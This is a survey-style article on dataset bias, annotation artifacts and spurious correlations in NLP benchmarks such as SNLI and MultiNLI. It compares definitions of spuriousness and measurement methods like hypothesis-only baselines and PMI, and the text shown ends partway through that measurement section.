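# Standardised benchmarks for measuring dataset bias and spurious correlations in NLP

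## Dataset bias and how it inflates test scores

In natural language processing (NLP), dataset bias is a regularity in a dataset that predicts an example's label but is not part of the task the dataset was meant to test. If the fake articles in a news corpus happen to be longer than the real ones, length predicts the label, although length is not evidence that a story is false. A model that learns this regularity scores well on the corpus's own test examples but may fail on articles from elsewhere. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) surveyed 69 papers on the problem in English-language inference and reading comprehension alone, 55 of them from 2018 and 2019.

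Much of this work concerns text classification, in which a model assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as fake or real. A large share of the known cases of dataset bias come from one classification task, natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "Entails" is used loosely here to mean that a person who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true.

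*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) includes the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is labelled entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is labelled neutral, since the premise doesn't give her reasons. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is labelled contradiction.

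### How a habit becomes a cue

The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones the hypotheses.

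Workers who have to write many false captions look for quick ways to do it, and negation is one of the quickest. For a caption describing a man singing in a choir, the false version was "nobody is singing". Enough workers did this that the wording reveals the answer. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, counted two-word sequences in SNLI and found that "nobody is" indicates contradiction with odds of 222 to 1. Yet negation does not by itself make a contradiction, since "The dog is not running" follows from "The dog is asleep".

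Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning dataset biases that come from how annotators wrote or labelled the examples. A classifier that never saw a premise still picked the right label for 67% of SNLI's test examples, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. A dataset can have this bias even if every label is correct, as the label on "nobody is singing" is, because the bias is in the mix of examples.

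A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned and that exploits an association of this sort. The association itself usually goes by the name of spurious correlation, a term whose exact definition researchers dispute. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, trace shortcuts partly to the standard way of training on biased data, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM chooses the model's parameters θ so as to minimise the average error over all n training examples:

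(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for text xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. If "not" goes with contradiction nine times out of ten, a rule that looks only for "not" lowers the average penalty considerably, and its error on the tenth case adds little back. The survey *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) adds that training error falls fastest when a model concentrates on the most frequent words, many of which are shortcut features.

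A debiasing method is a training or data procedure that aims to stop a model from relying on spurious correlations. Some methods remove or rewrite training examples, while others keep the data unchanged and give more weight to examples where relying on such a correlation gives the wrong answer.

### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually shuffle a dataset, train on one part (often 80%) and test on the rest. Testing on held-out examples can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training data, but not that it has learned a shortcut. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses contain "not" and that 900 of them are contradictions. A random split keeps that proportion at about 90% in both the training and test data. The rule "if 'not', then contradiction" therefore works about equally well on both, and the test score does not show that a model relies on it.

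Du and colleagues write the condition for in-distribution testing as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), meaning that the test data have the same distribution of texts X and labels Y as the training data. In out-of-distribution testing, the two distributions differ. An association between a word and a label is a property of P(X, Y), so an association in the training distribution also holds in the test distribution when the two are the same.

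Splitting a dataset more carefully helps only if the split separates the source of the bias. Bowman and colleagues made sure that each photo caption occurs in only one of SNLI's training, development and test sets, so a model cannot benefit from having already seen a premise. But the workers' habits still appear in both the training and test sets. Tan and colleagues compared the word pairs that best predict the label and found roughly similar proportions of labels in the two sets, though the test set is about fifty times smaller, so its counts are less precise.

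Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, isolated the effect in a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the original pictures equally well, so only an out-of-distribution test can show which of them the network learned to use.

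It is harder to establish how much of a real test score comes from such rules. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "easy" examples, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three NLI models they tried scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that artifacts inflate performance. The gap is an imperfect measure of that inflation, because the easy part also contains valid inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal", and the hard part may be harder for a careful reader too. The model had also learned more than the artifacts, since 72.7% is far above chance on a three-way choice.

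Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tested models on new text from similar sources and found that random splits overestimated performance in all seven tasks. In a task that involved detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, a model made about 80% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new samples. Rankings also changed. Removing one component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits (from 0.962 to 0.952) but slightly raised it on new text (from 0.927 to 0.930). These gaps reflect every difference between the old and new text, including changes in language over time, so dataset bias explains only part of them.

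*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), a single-author preprint on fake news in Urdu, gives an example with an easily visible cue. In one corpus, the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A multilingual language model trained on 80% of that corpus had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.929 on the remaining 20%. Haroon then tested a model trained on this corpus on a second one, which had about as many real articles as fake ones and an average length of roughly 160 to 170 words for both. The model labelled 99.7% of the articles fake. A rule that long articles are fake would produce this result, but the two corpora also differ in subject, with more politics in the first and more cricket and film in the second.

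### Where the patterns come from

The length cue in the Urdu corpus came from how its compilers gathered the texts. Genuine news often arrived as brief wire dispatches, while the fabricated stories tended to be longer opinion pieces. The choice of source also affected SNLI, whose premises describe photos of people and animals doing things. "Sleeping" therefore contradicts almost any of them, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that "cat" turns up so often in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. More varied sources seem to help. A later corpus, Multi-Genre NLI (MultiNLI), used a similar writing procedure but, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes, took its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English. The strongest word pair that Tan and colleagues found in MultiNLI, "and never", favoured contradiction by only 8 to 1.

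Instructions to annotators are a second source of bias. SNLI's guidelines showed workers one example, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Gururangan and colleagues found similar patterns throughout the corpus, with "animal" and "outdoors" in entailments and clauses of purpose in neutral hypotheses. They think the example probably primed the workers, though they did not compare it with other instructions.

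Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found some support for priming in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, where they gave the SNLI instructions to language models instead of people. "There", the first word of the sample entailment, became a strong sign of entailment in the models' output, and "catch", from the sample neutral sentence, became a sign of neutrality in Llama 2's hypotheses.

The artifacts also depend on who writes the examples, and they grew stronger when a single language model replaced 2,500 people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict what the people in the caption were doing. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the datasets from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, against 72% on the human-written one. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may produce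 different artifacts. Doing without writers altogether is also hard. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) describes two attempts to generate sentence pairs automatically and have people only label them, but the main results were "clearly negative".

The last source is chance. If a rare word occurs in five training hypotheses and the three labels are equally common, all five will share a label with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. Among 10,000 such words, about 120 would look like perfect predictors. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "overfitting features" for features like these, which work on the training data but fail on in-distribution test data. A random split therefore protects against coincidences in the training data, but not against the other sources, which affect the whole dataset before it is split.

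### Dataset bias and social bias

Some NLP papers use "bias" in its everyday sense of prejudice, to mean stereotypes about groups of people or unequal treatment of them. Dataset bias is a statistical notion that doesn't imply prejudice. For example, the word "sleeping" signals a contradiction in SNLI, but this harms no one outside the field. Stereotypes in a dataset also need not predict its labels. Proebsting and Poliak studied the two kinds of bias separately on the same data, looking first for words that reveal the label and then for words that cluster around terms for gender, race and age. In the second study, they found that "man" and "men" appeared with words for violence, work and physical activity, regardless of the sentence's label.

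The two overlap when the feature that predicts the label refers to a group of people. For example, the training data for a toxic-comment classifier may name some religious or sexual minorities mostly in abusive comments. A classifier trained on this data with ERM will learn to treat comments that name those groups as toxic, and will flag a harmless sentence in which someone mentions their own faith. The mechanism is the same as with "not" and contradiction, but here the errors affect particular groups of people. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar case in which a model that predicted hiring decisions from résumés favoured men.

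### Three separate questions

Three claims need separate evidence: that a dataset has artifacts, that models trained on it exploit them, and that a proposed method fixes those models. Papers on this subject often treat each claim as if it followed from the one before. Schlegel and colleagues group the methods in their survey similarly, into those that examine data, those that examine models and those that try to improve training.

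Whether a dataset is biased depends on the data alone. A benchmark for dataset bias would have to measure how well a feature predicts the label and what share of the examples contain it, since even a perfect cue matters little if it is rare. It would also need an argument that the feature lies outside the task, which no statistic can provide. Geirhos and colleagues say of their stars and moons example that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

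Finding a bias in a dataset does not show whether a given model uses it. Tan and colleagues trained two models on SNLI and then shuffled the premises, which paired each hypothesis with an unrelated premise. A model that ignored cues in the hypothesis should have matched the original labels about a third of the time. One model matched them 50% of the time and the other 40.5%, so the two relied on the bias to different degrees despite being trained on the same data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, use a thought experiment to make the general point that a person who learns a task from examples full of giveaways may still learn to do it properly.

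They tested this by rewriting the context in 600 examples so that the correct label changed while the sentence containing the cue stayed the same. Their model followed the new context in at least three quarters of cases for nearly every kind of label change, but in only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. However, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, finds that models may still rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data. A benchmark for this reliance therefore has to be run on each model separately, with examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, such as those in HANS, a challenge set for NLI.

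Testing whether a debiasing method helps requires comparing a model trained with the method to one trained without it. The original test set is not suitable for this comparison. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) points out that, for image classifiers, the spurious pattern is usually helpful on that set, so a method that removes it may appear to make the model worse. A benchmark would have to compare the two models on data where the spurious pattern does not help. It would also have to report in-distribution accuracy, because Bihani and Rayz note that some debiasing methods lower it.

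It should also include biases that the method's designers did not have in mind. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a test of answering questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. Most methods that did well on it exploited knowledge of how its makers had arranged the data, and many would fail or need considerable rework if the bias had a different source.

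## What makes a correlation spurious

In a collection of film reviews, both "Spielberg" and "wonderful" predict a positive verdict. Steven Spielberg's name does so because his films tend to get good reviews, although the name itself doesn't express praise. Most readers would call the correlation with "Spielberg" spurious and the one with "wonderful" genuine. A benchmark for spurious correlations needs a rule for distinguishing the two, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones.

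Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal, for example because chance or a common cause produced it. Machine learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used it. Far more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm (80) or would play no part in a human's judgement (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons, which can conflict. For example, Spielberg's name may keep predicting good reviews for years, so the correlation would generalise but still be irrelevant to the task.

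*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spuriousness relative to a task, so a correlation can be real and still be spurious. Water birds do tend to appear in front of water, but the background isn't what makes a bird a water bird. Other spurious correlations come from the way someone collected the data, as when a photographer's signature marks the pictures of one kind of bird.

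### Sorting words by hand

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call the correlation between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be "a determining factor" in labelling the sentence. Two annotators used this criterion to separate genuine from spurious correlations among words that a simple classifier had weighted heavily in four datasets, two of reviews and two of toxic and harmless comments. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. Of the labelled words, 90 of the 264 from film reviews and 119 of the 219 from Kindle book reviews were spurious.

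Wang and Culotta then tried to predict these judgements automatically. For each sentence s that contains a word w, their method looks for a sentence s* with a very similar context but a different word in that position. It then averages the difference between the two labels over all N sentences that contain w:

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

The label y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The positive fragment "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches the negative fragment "it's rare to see a movie that", so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive fragment ending in "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive fragment ending in "under the direction of kevin", so the pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

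Good matches are often missing, so the final classifier also used measures of how close each match was. Given one genuine and one spurious word, it ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting the words it rated most likely to be spurious improved a film-review classifier on sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label, but made it worse where they pointed to the right one.

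The criterion works well for words that carry a meaning of their own, but less well for "not" in NLI. Removing "not" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label, so the word is a determining factor and its correlation with contradiction would count as genuine, even though "not" is one of the best-known artifacts in the field. The formal definitions differ mainly in how they treat words like this.

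### No single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They hold that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. An unbiased dataset would satisfy

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y|

for every label y and every feature xᵢ, where xᵢ usually stands for the presence of a word and |Y| is the number of labels. Half of all reviews containing "amazing" would then be positive, and a third of all NLI hypotheses containing "not" would be contradictions.

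Gardner and colleagues argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can occur in a sarcastic sentence or after a negation, and a competent reader takes this into account. They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately. But they think the correlation is better evidence of how often reviewers use the word than of whether a machine understands language, so a test of understanding should exclude it.

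They explain violations with a simple model of annotator bias. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased distribution but dislikes using "amazing" in a negative review, and throws away such examples with probability rᵢ. Out of 200 drafts with the word, 100 are positive and 100 negative. If rᵢ is 0.5, the writer keeps all the positive drafts and about 50 of the negative ones, so two thirds of the remaining drafts are positive. In general, the biased share is

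p_b(y | xᵢ) = 1/(2 − rᵢ)

The share is 0.5 without bias and approaches 1 as rᵢ approaches 1. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged but reduces the random noise around it, so a significance test can detect more artifacts in a larger dataset. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but it doesn't help with habits they share, such as those from reading the same instructions.

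Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument extends beyond single words. Context can reverse "very good" as easily as "good", as in "not very good", so correlations with word pairs would have to be spurious too. The same is true of longer phrases, and a dataset without these correlations would leave nothing to learn. They also think a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, even though some contexts overturn them.

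Gardner and colleagues make an exception to their own rule in the task of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it ("ate spaghetti with forks" or "with meatballs"). After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, but they don't count this correlation as an artifact because English grammar nearly guarantees it. They also admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from a similar statistical definition but also makes an exception for sentiment words, on the grounds that they are what a sentiment task measures.

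### Changing the feature should not change the prediction

Another approach starts from the behaviour of a model. A tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks that a sentiment classifier gives the same answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of test into a formal condition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the cuisine. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

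f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases with probability zero. A model that violates the condition depends on something that its makers consider irrelevant.

The condition has no meaning until Z is chosen, and Veitch and colleagues leave that choice, which varies with the task, to the analyst. In one experiment, they predicted whether shoppers had voted a product review helpful and treated the review's sentiment as Z. Swapping "good" for "bad" should then leave the prediction unchanged, although in a sentiment task it should change the prediction.

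The meaning of "everything else" depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Shoppers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the label. The writers of MultiNLI, like those of SNLI, started from the label. Veitch and colleagues therefore treat MultiNLI as a dataset in which the label causes the text, and take Z to be the writer's decision to use a negation word. Changing Z then means writing a different sentence for the same label. A writer who wanted a false caption for the singing choir but avoided negation might have written "everyone is silent" instead of "nobody is singing". Both are contradictions, so the model should give the same answer for each. Changing "nobody is singing" to "somebody is singing" is a different intervention because it changes the label.

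Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can observe X(z) and X(z′) together. The condition does have consequences that are visible in such data:

- If the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions are independent of Z among examples that share a label.
- If the text causes the label, and Z and the label are linked by a common cause but not by the way examples were selected, the predictions are independent of Z across the whole dataset.

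A model can satisfy either of these conditions without being invariant, but they still work as training penalties. On MultiNLI, the penalty for the correct causal direction greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, though it slightly reduced overall accuracy. The penalty for the other direction brought no improvement.

Invariance can also stop a model from using good evidence. An enthusiastic shopper may write a longer, more detailed review, and the detail may make it more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use that detail, because sentiment affected how much there was, even if detail makes reviews helpful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best invariant model does not always have the best worst-case performance when the correlation between Z and the label changes.

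### Why the two conditions differ

Whether a word is informative about a label depends on frequencies in a dataset, while whether the label is invariant to the word depends on what would happen if the text changed. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can be uninformative even if changing it could change the label, and informative even if changing it would not. Each sentence in the grammar has a topic, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, as in "the pizza was great" or "the sushi wasn't great". The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective.

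Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. In the grammar, a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this preference, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of sentences about pizza are positive. If α is 0.6, 80% of them are positive. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. This is the classic form of a spurious correlation.

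Suppose a dataset contains four sentences in equal numbers. "It was great" and "it wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "it was disappointing" and "it wasn't great" are negative. Each verb and each adjective occurs equally often with both labels, so none of them is informative on its own. The dataset therefore satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition perfectly, even though changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the label.

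Such a balance is very unlikely in practice. If reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, then 90% of the sentences with "great" will be positive. This is not bias under any reasonable definition, and Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators too much for violations of their condition. A larger grammar would need even more such coincidences, so almost no dataset could satisfy the condition for every word.

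Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words, such as an actor's name in a film review, that predict the label even though the label doesn't depend on them under a plausible causal model. This gives a much shorter list, but someone has to supply the causal model. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge of the task.

In the toy grammar, negation affects the sentiment just as the adjective does, so neither informativeness nor invariance gives a reason to treat the two differently. Yet most researchers would object to a model that associates "not" with a label but accept one that associates "great" with a label. Eisenstein thinks this preference needs a separate justification and suggests looking across many tasks, where each feature should directly inform only a few labels.

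### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that the term "spurious" covers two kinds of feature, which models should treat differently. A model should ignore a director's name, but it should take "not" into account without relying on that word alone, since nobody can label "The differential will not grow" correctly without noticing the negation.

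They express the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label that a text would have if feature Xᵢ had the value xᵢ. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the feature and label y would lose that label if the feature changed:

PN = p(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone added the feature:

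PS = p(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

A feature's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over the contexts in which the feature could change. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. Irrelevant and necessary features both have a low PS, but PN is low for irrelevant features and high for necessary ones.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis has a high PN for entailment but is not sufficient for it. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", which reuses most of its words. Replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor". But "The doctor paid the actor" has the same words as the original hypothesis and does not follow from the premise.

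An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports treating the two kinds differently. They added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant cue for the neutral label, then erased chosen features from a model's internal representation of the text. Erasing "!!" made little difference to accuracy. Erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the group they examined, which included pairs with high overlap and no entailment, because the model needed to represent the overlap to get these pairs right.

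The distinction is more useful than the definition of spuriousness. Joshi and colleagues concede that context can alter the effect of almost any feature, so almost every feature has a PS below 1 and is spurious to some degree. They suggest accepting features with a high PS as genuine, but give no threshold. A high PN also does not show that a correlation in a particular dataset is harmless. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction, yet *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this correlation is absent from text written under more natural conditions than crowdsourcing.

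### Five hard cases

The four papers do not all discuss the same examples. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, classify directors' names, "not" and word overlap, but not identity terms. The following classifications come from applying each definition to five standard cases.

| Feature | Gardner and colleagues | Veitch and colleagues | Eisenstein | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in a positive review | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious: it predicts the sentiment but doesn't affect it | Spurious and irrelevant |
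| "Good" in a sentiment task | Spurious | Genuine | Genuine: it affects the sentiment | Often necessary; genuine if its PS is high enough |
| "Not" in an NLI hypothesis | Spurious | Spurious if the writer knew the label first | Not spurious without a further argument | Spurious but necessary |
| Word overlap in NLI | Spurious if overlap counts as a simple feature | Spurious if the writer knew the label first | Not spurious without a further argument | Spurious but necessary |
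| Identity term in a toxic comment | Spurious | Spurious if Z is the group named | Spurious if naming another group would leave the label unchanged | Spurious; necessary in some comments only |

All four definitions classify "Spielberg" as spurious. They differ on "good", where Gardner and colleagues' classification is hard to accept for anyone who wants to measure sentiment rather than general linguistic competence. They also differ on "not", partly because Veitch and colleagues consider another sentence the writer could have produced for the same label, while Joshi and colleagues replace the word and check whether the label stays the same.

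Identity terms raise a separate difficulty because their correlation with toxicity may reflect the world accurately. Minority groups receive a great deal of abuse online, as Bell and Wang point out, so the correlation may also hold on new data. Bell and Wang object to models using it because of the harm to those groups. Wang and Culotta also object, but because the groups' names are not themselves toxic. Veitch and colleagues equate invariance to a protected attribute such as race with counterfactual fairness, one of several formal definitions of fair treatment.

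A group's name can still affect the correct label. Replacing "immigrants" with "Mondays" in "I hate immigrants" makes a toxic comment harmless. "My neighbour is an immigrant" is harmless and stays harmless if "immigrant" becomes "nurse". A model should give the same answer when one group's name replaces another's, but its answer should depend on whether the comment attacks people.

### What a benchmark has to label

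Gardner and colleagues' definition requires the least work to apply. A benchmark needs only the ordinary task labels and a list of features, which are enough to count how often each feature occurs with each label. For SNLI, this means testing about 28,000 words. The resulting long list of correlations puts "cat" and "not" in the same category.

Under counterfactual invariance, a benchmark has to name Z, record its value for every example and state whether the label or the text came first. To test a model directly, it also needs pairs of texts that differ only in Z, and people must confirm that both texts in a pair have the same correct label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls this an invariance test and distinguishes it from a sensitivity test, in which a minimal edit changes the correct label and the prediction should change too.

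Eisenstein's proposal also requires someone to judge, for each feature that predicts the label, whether the label depends on it. Wang and Culotta's annotators made similar judgements about 113 to 264 words per dataset, with little disagreement. Their tasks were sentiment and toxicity, though, and people may agree less about negation or word overlap.

Applying Joshi and colleagues' categories in full takes a lot of labelling, because edited texts need labels both with the feature removed and with it added. But the categories determine which test is appropriate. An invariance test, which replaces a word and expects the same prediction, suits "Spielberg". For "not", that test would often mark correct answers as errors, so a benchmark needs examples that all contain the word but have different labels.

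Even then, the rest of the text has to change, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. It classified 93.6% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly, but 56.2% of the HANS pairs, many of which also require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive. A benchmark for necessary features therefore has to label the constructions that distinguish its examples, so that users can tell whether errors come from a shortcut or from grammar the model hasn't learned.

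## Measuring bias in a dataset

The definitions classify words such as "not" differently, but the association between a word and the label can be measured whichever definition is used. The measures in this section require only a dataset, not a model to test. Some involve training a classifier, but only to examine the data.

### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened training set and tests it on the shortened test set. The model's accuracy is then compared with that of always guessing the most common label. If the task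 is supposed to require both the premise and the hypothesis, a large gap means that some labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

The method became common in NLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It scored 67% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test examples from the same kinds of source as the training data and 52.3% on examples from other kinds, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label.

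Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network that saw only the hypotheses on ten datasets. On six, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on datasets with hypotheses written by people, with 69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI and about 55% against 35% on MultiNLI. Hypotheses in other datasets also contained clues to the label. On a dataset that a program had generated from older annotations of the participants in events, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published result using both sentences. In another dataset, a program had replaced single words, and some of the non-entailed hypotheses were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations".

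Poliak and colleagues add that a model that sees only the hypothesis may also be using world knowledge, which they consider more defensible than using quirks of the data. One of their datasets contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A reader who knows this is true might guess that a science text supports it. The baseline's accuracy doesn't distinguish such guesses from reliance on artifacts.

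Román Jaimes (2025) reports a more recent replication in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. ELECTRA-Small, a small language model from 2020, reached 89.4% on SNLI when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis, where chance is 33.3%. Román Jaimes argues that 61.6% is the proper baseline for judging an NLI model, since a model can reach it without reading the premise.

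The 61.6% is lower than the 67% from fastText and the 70.1% that Feng and colleagues obtained with BERT, a language model from 2018, on the same dataset. Each figure is therefore a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal, and it depends on the classifier and how well it was trained. Comparing two datasets by this measure requires the same classifier and training procedure for both.

### False alarms and missed cues

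A successful partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model given the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger point out that a model without the premise has to rely on artifacts. A model given both sentences can also use the context, and on their rewritten examples it usually did. They therefore consider the baselines useful for examining datasets but not for judging what models have learned.

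A dataset can still contain spurious cues when a partial-input baseline fails. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting cues in SNLI. In one version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model cannot do better than chance, since every hypothesis occurs equally often with each label, but a model that sees both sentences can read the answer from the premise.

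A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so they built another version that defeats both baselines. They added one of three code words (A, C or E) to the premise and another (B, D or F) to the hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral, and the other six combinations follow a similar pattern. Each code word alone appears with all three labels, but the premise and hypothesis code words together determine the label.

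They also found a milder case in SNLI that nobody had planted. Their hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For instance, the model learned that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction if the premise's last noun is "camera", apparently because children in the captions tend to smile at cameras. A person who saw only "camera" would not draw that conclusion.

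The score can also be low because the classifier is too weak. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The hypotheses repeat the premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", so they contain nearly everything needed to answer. The hypothesis-only model still scored 49.95%, the same as guessing, and the best published model that used both sentences scored 49.5%. No available model could do the task, so the low score is little evidence that the dataset is unbiased.

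Filtering examples with these baselines has a similar problem. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, uses wrong answers selected to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which was much stronger and had the full input, then solved the test easily. Filtering can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for "not a contradiction".

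### Counting words and labels

A partial-input baseline doesn't identify the words responsible for its score. The simplest way to find them is to compute, for each word w and label y, the share of the hypotheses with w that have the label y:

p(y | w) = count(w, y) / count(w)

For each word, Poliak and colleagues calculated the share of hypotheses containing it that have a given label. They then estimated how much of a dataset is affected by counting the hypotheses that contain at least one word whose share is above a chosen threshold. A drawback is that a word that occurs only once always has a share of 100% for the label it appears with.

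Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the share with the label's overall frequency:

PMI(w, y) = log [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))] = log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the word and the label are unrelated. If a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, half of them labelled as contradictions, and each label makes up a third of the dataset, the word's PMI with the contradiction label is log₂(0.5 / 0.333), or 0.58 bits. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, ranks higher, with a PMI of 1.58 bits, although one occurrence is too few to show an association.

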